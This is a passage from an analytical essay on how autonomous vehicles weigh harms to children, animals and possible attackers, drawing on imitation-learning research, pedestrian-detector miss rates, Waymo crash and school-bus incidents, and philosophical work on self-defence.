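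The formula uses the same *q* for the child and the dog, but each needs its own if they move differently. The car can then treat them differently even when the harms are equal. Suppose both harms are 20. A child who is about to run out has a *q* of 0.5 and an expected harm of 10, so the car brakes. A calm dog has a *q* of 0.2 and an expected harm of 4, so the car doesn't brake. If the dog had the higher *q* and the child were standing still, the same car would brake for the dog and drive past the child. Someone who saw only the first case could wrongly conclude that the car puts children first.

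A very high *H* also has drawbacks. The car can brake without a confident detection, but its behaviour now depends on whether the detector puts the chance of a child at 0.3% or 1%, and a detector trained on a couple of thousand boxes of children may not be that accurate. A low threshold also makes the car brake hard more often for dogs and plastic bags, which passengers dislike and following drivers don't expect. If a lorry close behind raises *B* to 50, the threshold rises to 9.6%.

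NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* shows what such costs can look like in a real system. In the last stage of training, the model proposes paths and receives a score for each. One part of the score rates the path itself:

*r* = λ₁‖*x*(predicted) − *x*(expert)‖² + λ₂·𝕀[collision] + λ₃·*J*

The first term measures how far the path strays from the one a human driver took, and the third measures how jerky it is. The middle term is 1 if the path leads to a collision and 0 otherwise, so the penalty is the same whatever the car would have hit. This is the case where *H* equals *h*. A uniform penalty isn't necessarily dangerous, because a large one makes the car avoid both children and dogs, but the model can't learn from it which to prioritize.

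Other parts of the training might teach the system to treat a child differently from a dog. Human drivers presumably leave more room for a child, so some of the difference may come from the first term. Annotators also recorded which objects explained each driver's decision. The paper's example types are vehicle, pedestrian, cyclist and vulnerable road user. They don't include children or animals, although annotators could add further details. The list of rules also covers school buses. A car that stops for a school bus protects children without detecting any, because legislators worked out the danger beforehand.

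Roff thinks it would be absurd to treat the vehicle as having a duty not to kill, but reasonable to question the engineers who chose its objectives. She could ask them about *H* and *h* if the vehicle used an explicit planner, but might have to ask whose driving it copied if it used an end-to-end network.

### Copying the driver

Imitation learning trains a system to reproduce what human demonstrators did in recorded situations. The simplest version, behavioural cloning, pairs what the sensors registered at each moment with how the driver steered, braked or accelerated. Training adjusts a neural network until it can predict the driver's action from the sensor data.

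With imitation, nobody has to choose a value for *h*. If drivers brake harder for children than for dogs, a model that copies them well will too, so it benefits from their upbringing without having had one. But it copies only what they did. *Alpamayo-R1* describes imitation as a stand-in for the real goal of serving whatever the driver was trying to achieve. Two drivers who each slow down as much for a dog as for a child may have very different views about which matters more, but their recordings will be the same. Their driving would differ only in an emergency, and recordings contain few of those. Developers also filter the recordings. NVIDIA's annotators, for example, threw out clips of illegal or unsafe driving, so the model copies a sample that is better than ordinary driving.

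A network can learn the wrong cue from an accurate record of good driving. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes two hypothetical networks that learn to drive from the same recordings. The first network's images include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes, while the second's have the dashboard masked. Both predict the driver's braking well, but on the road only the second brakes for pedestrians. The first brakes only when the light is on, and since the light comes on only after the brakes do, it may never start braking.

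The error stays hidden during training because the light and the braking always occur together in the recordings. It appears when the network takes over, because the sensor readings then depend on the network's actions instead of the driver's. De Haan and colleagues point to an experiment by Wang and others in a realistic driving game. One network received the car's past positions as well as the current view, while an otherwise identical one received only the current view. The network with past positions was better at predicting new examples of human driving, but it drove only about half as far (145 against 269) and had nearly twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4). The collision counts varied a lot between runs, so the distances are the better evidence.

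A school warning sign could become a shortcut of the same kind. A network could learn to slow down for the sign, rather than for the pupils as drivers do, and then drive too fast past a child on a street with no sign.

De Haan and colleagues proposed a remedy. They train one network that can work with any combination of its inputs switched off, then find out which combination leads to good driving. They either ask an expert what to do in situations where versions of the network using different inputs disagree, or let the versions act and compare the results. Neither method is easy to use when the situation involves a child in the road. As they note, one can't put a human driver into dangerous situations to see what happens, and testing the versions near real children would be unacceptable, so in practice this has to be done in simulation.

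The fault still occurs despite that remedy. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) lists several forms of it, including driving networks that learn from the speed reading that a stopped car stays stopped. Each form has needed its own fix, and nobody has shown that any of these fixes works for another form. Some researchers blame feedback from the network's own actions rather than causal confusion, but both explanations describe the same failures. More data may not help, because in the set-up that the paper analyses, the network can get a perfect imitation score by copying part of its input, however much driving is recorded.

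### Knowledge from outside the road

A driver who sees a ball roll into the street knows that a child may run after it. Few driving recordings will show this, but people write about it, film it and warn each other about it. Developers now try to give driving systems such knowledge by building them on models already trained on large collections of text, images and video.

A vision-language-action model is a single network that takes in images and text and outputs driving or robot actions. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes such models as particularly promising for rare and ambiguous situations because they have broad knowledge of the world and can reason in steps. In the braking formula, knowing that a child may follow a ball into the road raises the estimated probability that a child is near, and the chance of hitting one, before any child is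 detectable, but it doesn't supply *H*. The model's training text also contains many attitudes towards children and dogs, but training on human paths reinforces their use only where they help the model match those paths.

*Alpamayo-R1* is a model of this kind. In about a tenth of a second, it writes a short explanation, such as "stopping because of a stop sign and crossing traffic", and then produces a path for the next six seconds. It learned from 700,000 clips with explanations, most of them written by other AI models. To guard against a form of causal confusion, annotators had to list the possible causes of a decision using only the two seconds before it.

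The explanations seem to improve the driving. NVIDIA compared a model that wrote explanations with one that had learned from paths alone. Each model proposed six paths for difficult scenes, and NVIDIA measured how far the best one was from the human driver's. The average distance was 0.87 metres with explanations and 0.99 metres without. In 75 demanding simulated scenarios, writing explanations cut close encounters with other road users by 25% and departures from the road by 35%. NVIDIA also tested the model in a car on city streets.

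These results support the claim that general knowledge and reasoning help in unusual scenes, but they provide little evidence about how a driving system treats children. The first test scores a system on how closely it drives like a human, whatever the human's reasons were. The second counts a close encounter with a toddler the same as one with a van. Its simulated pedestrians also follow their recorded paths whatever the car does, so a child never freezes or jumps back in response.

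The written explanations don't prove what the system is reacting to either. According to *Alpamayo-R1*, a model trained only to imitate explanations may produce ones that mention things that aren't in the scene or contradict what it then does. Further training with rewards improved the match between explanation and action by 37%. But a car that outputs "slowing for a child" and then slows may still be reacting to a nearby school sign. To find out, one would have to remove the child from the scene, keep the sign, and see whether the car still slows.

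NVIDIA has since released a larger model, Alpamayo 2 Super, for commercial use. NVIDIA argues that to handle rare events, a vehicle must work out what is going on as well as detect objects and predict their motion. The new model can write explanations for other systems to learn from. NVIDIA reports that on 8,000 clips, these explanations scored 0.652 for similarity to those of human experts. If a perfect match would score 1, many could differ from what an expert would have written.

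The other way to bring in outside knowledge is to simulate rare events. Waymo (2026) introduced a simulator built on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a huge and varied collection of videos. An engineer can describe a scene in words, and the simulator generates matching camera and lidar data, even for events that no Waymo car has recorded. The company's examples include an elephant, a lion, a Texas longhorn and a pedestrian dressed as a Tyrannosaurus rex. The pedestrian is very similar to the child in a dinosaur costume, the unfamiliar case discussed earlier.

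Engineers can also use the philosophers' method of changing one feature at a time in a simulated scene. In principle, they could run the same street twice, first with a child at the kerb and then with a dog, and compare how the car drives. This would show whether the car responds to the child or to the sign. Waymo's announcement shows clips of simulated scenes but gives no figures for how well its cars handled them.

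Simulating a hazard doesn't guarantee that the car will cope with it. One of Waymo's clips shows a flooded cul-de-sac, and in the same year the company recalled about 3,800 vehicles because they could drive into flooded roads. Raichelgauz, in *Autonomous cars need common sense*, takes this as a sign that driving systems still lack an experienced driver's judgment. He runs a company that develops driving software, so he has an interest in saying so. But his proposal to test for this judgment during routine driving, instead of waiting for crashes to show that it is missing, is useful. One of his test questions is whether the vehicle anticipates that a child near the kerb may suddenly run into the street.

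A simulator could run that scenario thousands of times, but someone would still have to decide what counts as a good response and score the car accordingly. Realistic odds that the child will run would also have to come from data on real streets.

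## How well do driving systems protect children and animals on real roads?

Waymo's driverless cars injure far fewer pedestrians per mile than human drivers do. But they have also driven past stopped school buses many times, even after a recall meant to prevent it, and in January 2026 one hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school. A car can be very good at avoiding the people it detects and still drive with too little caution where there may be children it hasn't detected yet.

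### How often detectors miss children

A detector's miss rate is the share of people present that it fails to find. Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Behind the Wheel*, measured it separately for children and adults. They tested eight detectors popular among researchers, using four sets of street images from Europe and the United States. Two annotators had marked the clearly visible pedestrians as adults (19,524) or children (591). A detector got credit for finding someone if its box and the annotators' box overlapped by more than half of the total area the two boxes covered.

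On average, the detectors missed 43.89% of the children and 23.75% of the adults. The miss rate was significantly higher for children in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and image set.

| Miss rates (Li and colleagues) | Adults | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all eight detectors | 23.75% | 43.89% |
| Average by day | 18.80% | 41.25% |
| Average at night | 37.72% | 63.20% |
| Faster R-CNN, which missed the fewest children | 5.24% | 26.06% |
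| PRNet, which missed the most | 44.69% | 61.25% |

The night figure for children is based on only about 70 children, so comparing two individual detectors is more informative. Faster R-CNN detects both adults and children much better than PRNet does, but it misses children about five times as often as adults, whereas PRNet misses them only 1.4 times as often. A better detector can therefore reduce the danger to children while increasing their share of the danger that remains.

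All eight are research detectors from 2023 or earlier that work on single camera images. A robotaxi also has lidar and tracks objects over time, so 44% is not the chance that a robotaxi will overlook a child. However, one of the eight, YOLOX, belongs to a family of detectors that the Apollo driving platform uses.

### Too few examples or too few pixels?

The detectors may miss children because they were trained on too few of them, or because children are small and easily hidden. Li and colleagues favour the second explanation, particularly size. When they plotted the sizes of the bounding boxes, the boxes around children and the boxes the detectors had missed were both mostly small, and none was more than 400 pixels high or 200 pixels wide.

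Because children are smaller than adults, a car may have to get closer to them before it can detect them. A child 1.1 metres tall who is 20 metres away takes up as many pixels in height as a 1.76-metre adult who is 32 metres away. If a detector needs that many pixels to recognise a person, the car has to get 12 metres closer to the child than to the adult before it can respond. At 30 km/h, covering that distance takes nearly a second and a half.

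But similar plots don't show that size explains the whole gap. To test that, Li and colleagues would have had to compare children with adults who look equally tall in the image and see whether the detectors still missed more of the children.

A shortage of examples could still explain the gap. Adults outnumber children 33 to 1 in these test images and about 100 to 1 in nuScenes, so detectors may learn what a pedestrian looks like almost entirely from adults. To check whether the imbalance affected their result, Li and colleagues randomly removed up to 80% of the adults from the test images. The gap hardly changed, as expected, because the detectors themselves were the same. To find out whether more examples would help, someone would have to retrain the same detector on data with more children.

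There is stronger evidence that concealment matters, although it doesn't concern age. Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, tested eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities. The detectors more often missed people who were side-on to the camera, had their legs together or had straight elbows. Hiding the hips, knees or ankles reduced detection more than hiding the head or shoulders. A child who steps out between two parked cars is side-on to the camera, and a bonnet may hide her legs.

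A miss rate also depends on how confident a detector must be for its guess to count. ALFNet, a detector in both studies, missed 7% of pedestrians when Khoshkdahan and colleagues counted every guess, but 61% when they counted only guesses with a confidence score of at least 0.75. Under the braking formula given earlier, a car should brake hard even for a 1% chance that the figure ahead is a child. A planner that follows this formula can use low-confidence guesses that a strict threshold would discard, but it will also brake for more false detections.

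Small size and concealment therefore probably explain a good part of the gap. Too few images of children in the training data may also contribute, but nobody has properly tested the effect of adding more. Neither explanation gives much support to the sceptic's view that machines lack the necessary human experience, since the remedy would be a sharper camera or more pictures of toddlers.

### Tempe and Cruise

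The Uber test vehicle that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe in 2018 detected her, but its software kept changing how it classified her. A driving system needs to classify something consistently to predict where it will go. Miss rates on still images can't reveal inconsistent classification, because each image is scored separately. The human safety driver behind the wheel was looking at her phone.

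In November 2023, The Intercept reported that internal documents from Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, recorded concerns about how well its cars recognised children and how carefully they drove near them. Cruise disputed that its cars put children at risk. The documents are a reason to take the detector studies seriously, since they suggest that engineers with private data and better sensors had similar worries. They don't show how often a Cruise car would have hit a child.

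Crash records don't answer that question either. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, reviewed the reports that robotaxi companies filed from 2021 to 2024. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Cruise vehicles were involved in 50 crashes serious enough that a person would probably have reported them to the police. But only Waymo voluntarily discloses how far its cars drive without a human, so the researchers couldn't calculate a crash rate for Cruise.

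### The collision in Santa Monica

On the morning of 23 January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody inside hit a nine-year-old girl in Santa Monica, California. She reported minor injuries and didn't need an ambulance. Two federal agencies are investigating: the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which looks for the causes of crashes, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicles and can seek recalls.

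NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), gives the fullest public account of the collision and draws on video from the car and a school security camera. The car had just dropped off a passenger at the stop sign in front of the school. It turned left and drove up the next street at 17 mph, past a queue of five vehicles facing the other way. The girl got out of the last vehicle, went round to its front and ran across the road through the gap between that vehicle and a stopped Chevrolet Suburban. The car braked but hit her with its front right bodywork.

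Waymo said the car had slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph when it hit her. Using its own model, the company estimated that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. Waymo often compares its cars with a hypothetical driver who is sober and watching the hazard. This is a demanding standard for reactions, because many real drivers near a school in the morning are distracted by things like looking for parking.

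Waymo's comparison puts the human driver in the same place at the same speed, so it covers only the driver's reaction once the child is visible. It leaves out anticipation, meaning what a driver does beforehand because a child might appear.

The speeds make it possible to estimate how much anticipation was worth here. A car that brakes at a steady rate *a* over a distance *d* slows from speed *u* to speed *v* according to

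*v*² = *u*² − 2*ad*

Going from 17 mph to 6 mph means that 2*ad* was 289 − 36 = 253, in squared miles per hour. For a car approaching at 15 mph, *u*² is only 225. If it had braked at the same point and just as hard, it would have stopped before reaching her. The human in Waymo's model reacts later and loses only 289 − 196 = 93. If that driver had approached at 11 mph, the same sum gives 121 − 93 = 28, which is an impact at a little over 5 mph. So an attentive human who had slowed to 11 mph in advance would have done about as well as the car did with its faster reactions at 17 mph. (Real braking isn't perfectly steady, so these speeds are approximate.)

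The collision happened in a school zone with a limit of 25 mph, but the figure of 15 mph matches the limit in an adjoining zone that ended about 40 feet earlier. A car doing 17 mph covers that distance in under two seconds. The children, the queue and the open car doors were also present beyond the sign, so a driver who understands the reason for the lower limit would probably keep to it a little longer.

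NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) mentions other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby during normal drop-off hours, all of which suggested that a child might run out. The agency is investigating whether the car was appropriately cautious in these surroundings, and how Waymo intends its cars to behave near schools at such times.

The car was driving 8 mph below the limit, which could mean that it did anticipate the children, but it had only just turned off from a stop sign and may still have been gathering speed. One test would be to measure how fast the same software takes the same turn on a Sunday, when nobody is about. If it also drives at 17 mph then, the children made no difference to its speed.

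### School buses

American drivers must stop and stay stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, so that they are already stationary if a child steps into the road.

Waymo's cars have often broken the rule against passing a stopped school bus. NHTSA opened its first investigation into this after a case in Atlanta on 22 September 2025, which the agency describes in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). The car approached from a side street and stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, near students who were getting off, and away along its other side.

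Waymo recalled the software of 3,067 vehicles that December. According to the company's filing in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the cars stopped or slowed for the buses as they should, but Waymo had also designed them not to hold up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. In August 2025, Waymo changed how its software predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove on to make room.

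Of the four steps set out at the start, these cars succeeded at detecting and classifying but failed at weighing. The software treated the bus as a vehicle that needed to get somewhere, when the reason for stopping was the children around it. Anyone who knows why the rule exists would find it absurd to pass the bus as a courtesy to it. This is some of the best evidence from real roads for the sceptical argument, because the system had the rule and the right label but nothing that represented the rule's purpose.

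Waymo's remedy was an ordinary software change, after which getting out of the way no longer took priority over staying stopped. It updated every affected car between 5 and 17 November 2025. No company could retrain three thousand human drivers in twelve days, but a single software release had also given the whole fleet the same fault.

After Waymo said it had updated its software, the school district in Austin, Texas, told NHTSA about five more incidents in November 2025 in which Waymo cars illegally passed school buses. In a letter quoted by GovTech, the district describes a car passing a stopped bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Waymo believed its cars had become better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

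A year later, on 9 November 2026, NHTSA announced an investigation into 2,895 Waymo vehicles and whether the recall had worked, according to *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters story in Claims Journal. Schools had recorded 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta, and the agency said that most of the incidents happened after Waymo had finished installing the fix. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports Waymo's reply that it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026. This may reflect better driving, but police and schools don't catch every violation, so the lack of citations doesn't prove that the vehicles have stopped passing school buses illegally.

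### When the human gets it wrong

One of the Austin cases also counts against the idea that human experience would solve the problem. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reconstructs it from video. On 12 January 2026, a bus stopped on a wide road to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped first, and three other vehicles then drove past the bus.

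The car sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to Waymo's remote assistance centre. While it waited, a fourth vehicle passed the bus. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The car then drove past the bus with the stop arms still out, and the vehicle behind it followed, but nobody was hurt.

The agent presumably had everything that the sceptic says a machine lacks, including a body, a childhood and years of seeing yellow buses. The agent still answered a simple factual question incorrectly, and the car should have stayed where it was. The NTSB hasn't yet determined why the agent made the mistake. The agent may have had a poor view, too little time or too many other cars to handle, and one mistake doesn't show how often remote agents are wrong.

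This case doesn't refute the sceptical argument, which holds that human experience is necessary for drawing such distinctions reliably, not that it is enough. But the case is evidence against the popular remedy of letting the machine handle routine driving and refer anything difficult to a person. A person can apply what they know about children and buses only if they see the scene properly and give it their attention. The design also let a single word from a person in Michigan override a stop that the car had already made. Waymo could have required stronger evidence for driving on than for waiting, since passing by mistake could kill a child, whereas waiting would only delay the car by a minute.

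The other five vehicles that passed the bus while it was picking up children presumably had human drivers with ordinary human experience, who probably knew what the stop arms meant. Drivers who know why a distinction matters may still fail to act on it when they are in a hurry, a pressure that doesn't affect a car with the right priorities in its software.

### Cats and dogs

Waymo's cars have also hit pets in San Francisco. In October 2025, one killed KitKat, a cat that lived in a neighbourhood shop. Waymo said the cat had darted under the car as it pulled away after a passenger pick-up. A few weeks later, another Waymo car hit a dog.

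A cat under a car is hard to detect with outward-facing sensors. A human driver can't see under the car either, but one who has just watched a cat go beneath the bumper will usually wait or get out and look, because people know that things continue to exist when they disappear from view. A driving system can do something similar if its tracker keeps a record of objects that have gone out of sight and its planner treats them as still there. The same ability would protect a small child who crouches in front of a bumper to pick up a ball, so animal deaths are worth investigating even for someone who cares only about people.

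These incidents are weak evidence of how a driving system ranks a dog against a child, because a car may also hit a dog that it didn't detect or couldn't avoid. Finding out whether a low penalty for hitting dogs played any part would require the car's internal records.

It is also hard to say whether robotaxis are better or worse for animals than human drivers. Waymo's safety comparison mainly measures injuries to road users and crashes in which an airbag goes off, and running over a cat normally causes neither. The police crash records used in the comparison also miss most of these collisions, because few people call the police after hitting a cat.

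### Injuries per mile

The case for the cars rests on their crash rates. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. They were involved in 7 crashes that injured a pedestrian, presumably including the crash with the girl in Santa Monica. The company estimates that average human drivers would have had 93 such crashes over the same distance in the same areas, which makes Waymo's total 93% lower.

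The Waymo count comes from crash reports that companies have to file with NHTSA, regardless of who was at fault. The human figure comes from police records in the same counties, excluding freeway crashes, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. Waymo then adjusts the human figure upward because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police.

Some of these choices could favour the company, but they would have to be badly wrong to change the conclusion. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the human figure falls from 93 to about 63, and the reduction is still 89%. Chance also matters because seven is a small count. The usual statistical range for that count is about 3 to 14, and even 14 would be about 85% below the benchmark of 93.

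The IIHS study *Rise of the machines* provides an independent check on Waymo's safety, though not for pedestrians specifically. IIHS researchers read the crash reports themselves and excluded crashes too minor for a person to report to the police. The study found that over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. The overall crash rate varied by city, from 76% lower in Phoenix to 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. The abstract limits the results to the driverless vehicles examined, so they don't extend to other companies' vehicles.

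Some limits of this comparison can't be corrected for. The human average includes drunk, exhausted and distracted drivers, so a car could beat it comfortably and still be less safe than a careful parent on a school run. Analysts also note that the cars drive only on city roads that Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). None of the cities gets much snow.

The greatest limitation for children is that the pedestrian figure combines all ages, but it still sets a rough bound. Even if all seven injured pedestrians were children, the cars would have a worse record with children than human drivers only if children accounted for fewer than 7 of the 93 expected crashes, or about 7.5%. A less extreme case is much more likely, and in that case the cars injure fewer children per mile as well.

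These figures leave out all 25 school-bus violations because no car hit anyone. To measure precaution, we would need to know how many stopped school buses the cars met, how many they passed, and how often human drivers pass them in the same places. Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally before it decided on the recall, but the company's filing doesn't include those rates.

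## How do people and machines tell a threat from a bystander?

In its injury figures, Waymo treats everyone outside the car as someone to protect, which is nearly always right. Occasionally, though, the passenger needs protection from a person outside. A threat is someone whose conduct endangers others, while a bystander is present but endangers no one. The man standing in the road in the scene described at the start could be either.

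One clear photograph is usually enough to tell a child from a dog, because they differ in shape and size, but a threat and a bystander may look exactly alike. A photograph of a man with his fist against a car window doesn't show whether he is trying to break it or warning the passenger about a flat tyre. The difference depends on the person's intention, their role (a police officer is allowed to stop traffic and a stranger isn't) and what happened a moment earlier. A driving system has to infer all of this from how people behave over time.

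### Attackers, falling people and bystanders

Thomson (1991), in *Self-Defense*, holds that whom people may harm to save their own lives doesn't depend on who is to blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* explains her view with two characters. Attacker is culpably trying to kill Victim. Falling Person has done nothing wrong, but will kill Victim by landing on him. Thomson thinks Victim may kill either of them, because each will otherwise violate Victim's right not to be harmed. Most philosophers accept this about Attacker, but many doubt that someone can violate a right just by falling.

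Michael Otsuka objected in 1994 that Falling Person is morally no different from a bystander. Smith (2023), in *Refuting Otsuka's MET*, quotes Otsuka's definition of a bystander as someone who "does not herself endanger your life" and isn't responsible for whatever does. Most people would say that Victim may not run over a bystander who is standing in his way, even if he has no other way to escape a danger. Otsuka argues that Falling Person has no more control over the danger than that bystander has, so Victim may not kill her either. He extends the argument to innocent aggressors, who do intend to kill but can't be held responsible, for example because someone has spiked their drink. Crooked Timber's *Libertarianism without inequality (4)* calls this conclusion counterintuitive. Smith objects that someone who is sure that Victim may kill Falling Person can instead conclude that he may sometimes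 kill a bystander too.

Jeff McMahan developed Otsuka's alternative, on which people become liable to defensive harm by being morally responsible for a danger, even if they are not to blame for it. One of his examples is a careful driver whose well-kept car goes out of control through freak bad luck and heads for a pedestrian. McMahan thinks the pedestrian may harm the driver to defend herself, because the driver chose to drive, knowing that cars carry this small risk.

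If a man attacks a car during a psychotic episode, Thomson would let the passenger defend herself as she could against a robber, but Otsuka wouldn't let her kill him. A camera can't reliably distinguish this man from a robber.

Even a careful person can mistake a bystander for a threat. In an example from Otsuka, you hold out your hand to a foreign dignitary, and a third party projects a realistic hologram of a pistol onto it. The dignitary, who is used to threats on her life, reasonably believes you are about to shoot her and draws her own gun. Psychologists have studied a more ordinary version of this mistake.

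### Mistaking a phone for a gun

In 2001 Keith Payne showed people a Black or a white face for a fifth of a second, followed by a picture of a gun or a hand tool, and asked them which object it was. They recognised guns faster after a Black face. When he made them answer within half a second, they also mistook tools for guns more often after a Black face than after a white one.

Joshua Correll and colleagues turned the task into a simple video game in 2002. A Black or white man appears against an ordinary background, holding either a gun or something harmless such as a phone. The player presses one button to shoot him if he is armed and another if he isn't. White players were quicker to shoot armed Black men than armed white men, and quicker to spare unarmed white men than unarmed Black men. With less time to respond, players made more mistakes, and they shot unarmed Black men more often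 than unarmed white men and failed to shoot armed white men more often than armed Black men.

Yara Mekawi and Konrad Bresin later combined 42 studies of this kind. Mekawi told NPR (2015) that people were quicker to shoot armed Black targets and more "trigger-happy" towards Black targets generally. "Trigger-happy" here means needing less evidence of a gun before shooting, rather than being bad at telling guns from phones. The average effects were small, roughly 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations.

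The bias doesn't appear under all conditions either. Stelter, Essien and colleagues (2023), in *Shooter biases and stereotypes among police and civilians*, found none among 330 police officers and civilians who had 630 milliseconds to respond. In a second study, with 290 participants and a limit of 850 milliseconds, both police and civilians showed it. This is puzzling because we would expect more time to help people correct a first impression. Pressing a button in a laboratory is also very different from confronting someone in the street, so we can't use any of these studies to estimate how often police shoot the wrong person.

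Correll and colleagues found that racial bias in decisions to shoot was larger among players who thought American culture strongly associates Black people with danger, whatever the players' own attitudes, and that Black and white players showed it about equally. The University of Colorado Boulder's *Police Officer's Dilemma*, a page from Correll's laboratory, reports that people's brain responses to Black and white targets differ about 230 milliseconds after the targets appear, and that people with a larger difference show more bias.

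People learn to recognise pistols and phones from their culture, which also teaches them prejudices about whom to fear. This complicates the sceptic's case, because some of the experience that machines lack makes people worse at telling threats from bystanders. If people label a machine's training clips by who looks dangerous, it will learn their prejudices along with their skill. Labels for conduct, such as "struck the window", leave less room for prejudice, although someone still has to choose which clips to label.

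### Passengers who couldn't leave

In January 2026, Doug Fulop was riding home through San Francisco in a Waymo with two other passengers. A man crossed the street in front of the car, turned back and began screaming at them. According to The Star's *Trapped! Inside a self-driving car during an anti-robot attack* (2026), which reprints a New York Times article, the man punched the windows, tried to lift the car and said he wanted to kill them for giving money to a robot. The car stayed where it was for about six minutes. Then bystanders began cheering the man on, which distracted him, and the car drove off once he had moved far enough away.

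A taxi driver would have had plenty of evidence of a threat. The man had already crossed the road and had no ordinary reason to come back, and after the first punch there was little doubt.

Sherman Watson had a similar experience that May. As his Waymo waited at a traffic light late at night, a man grabbed the bumper, and the car stayed put while he and a second man smashed its windows. Barmann (2026) reports in *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* that the attack lasted about ten minutes and that Watson couldn't even sound the horn. A human driver could have used the empty street as a cue, since two people who walk up to a waiting car at night when they could cross anywhere else probably want something from whoever is inside.

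Some cases involve no violence. In 2024 two men stood in front of Amina Green's car in San Francisco and asked for her phone number. They were facing her and made no attempt to cross, so a human driver would have realized that waiting for them was pointless. The Washington Post (2024) describes a rider called Stephanie whose robotaxi was followed by people in another car. A human driver who kept seeing the same car in the mirror could have taken another route, but Stephanie didn't know how to change the robotaxi's route and feared it would lead them to her home.

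The software may have been unable to tell a threat from a bystander, but that doesn't explain why the cars stayed put, because people at Waymo knew what was happening. Fulop called the support line during the attack and learned that Waymo would not direct the car away while someone was standing nearby. Jalopnik's *Passengers Threatened And Harassed In Driverless Taxis Feel 'Powerless' To Protect Themselves* reports that the operator in Green's case said they had watched the scene through the car's cameras. Remote support also declined Watson's request to move the car, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1599* (2026). In each case a person with ordinary human experience could recognise the threat, but under Waymo's policy this did not change what the car did.

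Waymo called the attack on Fulop a "rare occurrence". The refusal Watson got four months later suggests that the policy hadn't changed, and Barmann wrote in July 2026 that the company hadn't done much about the problem. Waymo's standing advice is to call 911 or press an emergency button in the app, according to Gazetteer SF.

Some riders do not want a car that would use force against attackers. The author Anders Sorman-Nilsson told the New York Times that he felt safe in a locked Waymo in Los Angeles while five men on e-bikes banged on its windows, and that a human driver might have panicked or made him hand over his wallet. Green still preferred Waymo to ride-hailing services, where some drivers had made her uncomfortable. A driverless car removes the possibility that the driver is the threat.

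### Why the car always yields

A rule of never moving towards a person requires no judgment about anyone's intentions. It protects the child, the workman, the drunk and the man coming to say something about the tyre, and fails only when the person in front is an attacker.

Attackers are rare, so even a very good detector of hostility would mostly raise false alarms. Suppose that one in 10,000 people who stand in front of a stopped car means harm, and that a detector flags 99% of attackers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Among 10,000 people, it will probably flag the one attacker and about 100 others, so only about 1% of the people it flags are attackers. Observing a person for longer can make the judgment much more reliable, and it would be close to certain if the person punched the windows for six minutes.

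How certain the car needs to be depends on what it plans to do. Let *t* be the probability that the man is an attacker, *D* the harm he would be expected to do to the passenger if the car stayed, and *r* the chance that moving off injures him. Let *A* be how much that injury counts if he is an attacker and *G* how much it counts if he is a bystander. Then moving off is better than staying when

*t* · *D* > *r*[*t* · *A* + (1 − *t*) · *G*]

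The values *D* = 50, *A* = 200 and *G* = 1000 are also invented. With these values, if pushing forward past the man has a 20% chance of injuring him, the car must be more than 95% sure that he is an attacker. If it can reverse away with only a 1% chance of injuring him, it needs to be only 17% sure.

The philosophers' dispute affects the value of *A*. Someone who thinks the man is innocent because he is psychotic may want his injury to count as much as a bystander's, so that *A* is also 1000. Pushing forward is then never justified with these numbers, but the threshold for reversing rises only from 17% to 20%. If there is a safe way out, a car can do nearly the right thing without anyone settling who is liable to defensive harm. The obvious improvement is therefore to have the car look for a safe way out, and to let a remote worker approve it, before anyone designs a car that threatens people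 by moving toward them. There won't always be one, since a man holding the bumper, as in Watson's case, may get hurt whichever way the car moves.

*D* is also much larger for some threats than for others. If the man has a gun and the expected harm is 1000, even pushing forward requires only about 17% certainty. The Autopian asks whether the legal standards for self-defence could reasonably apply to a machine that endangers attackers to protect its riders. The machine has no life to defend, so a closer human comparison is a taxi driver who defends a passenger. The driver can later tell a court what she saw and why she was afraid, whereas a company would have to defend a threshold it chose in advance for its whole fleet.

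A crowd in San Francisco's Chinatown destroyed a Waymo in February 2024. The car was empty and nobody was hurt, according to Popular Science's *A crowd torched a Waymo robotaxi in San Francisco*. A human driver would have noticed people gathering and left early, mostly for her own sake. Once people surrounded the empty car, staying put was the right choice, because there was no passenger to protect and saving a car doesn't justify running someone over.

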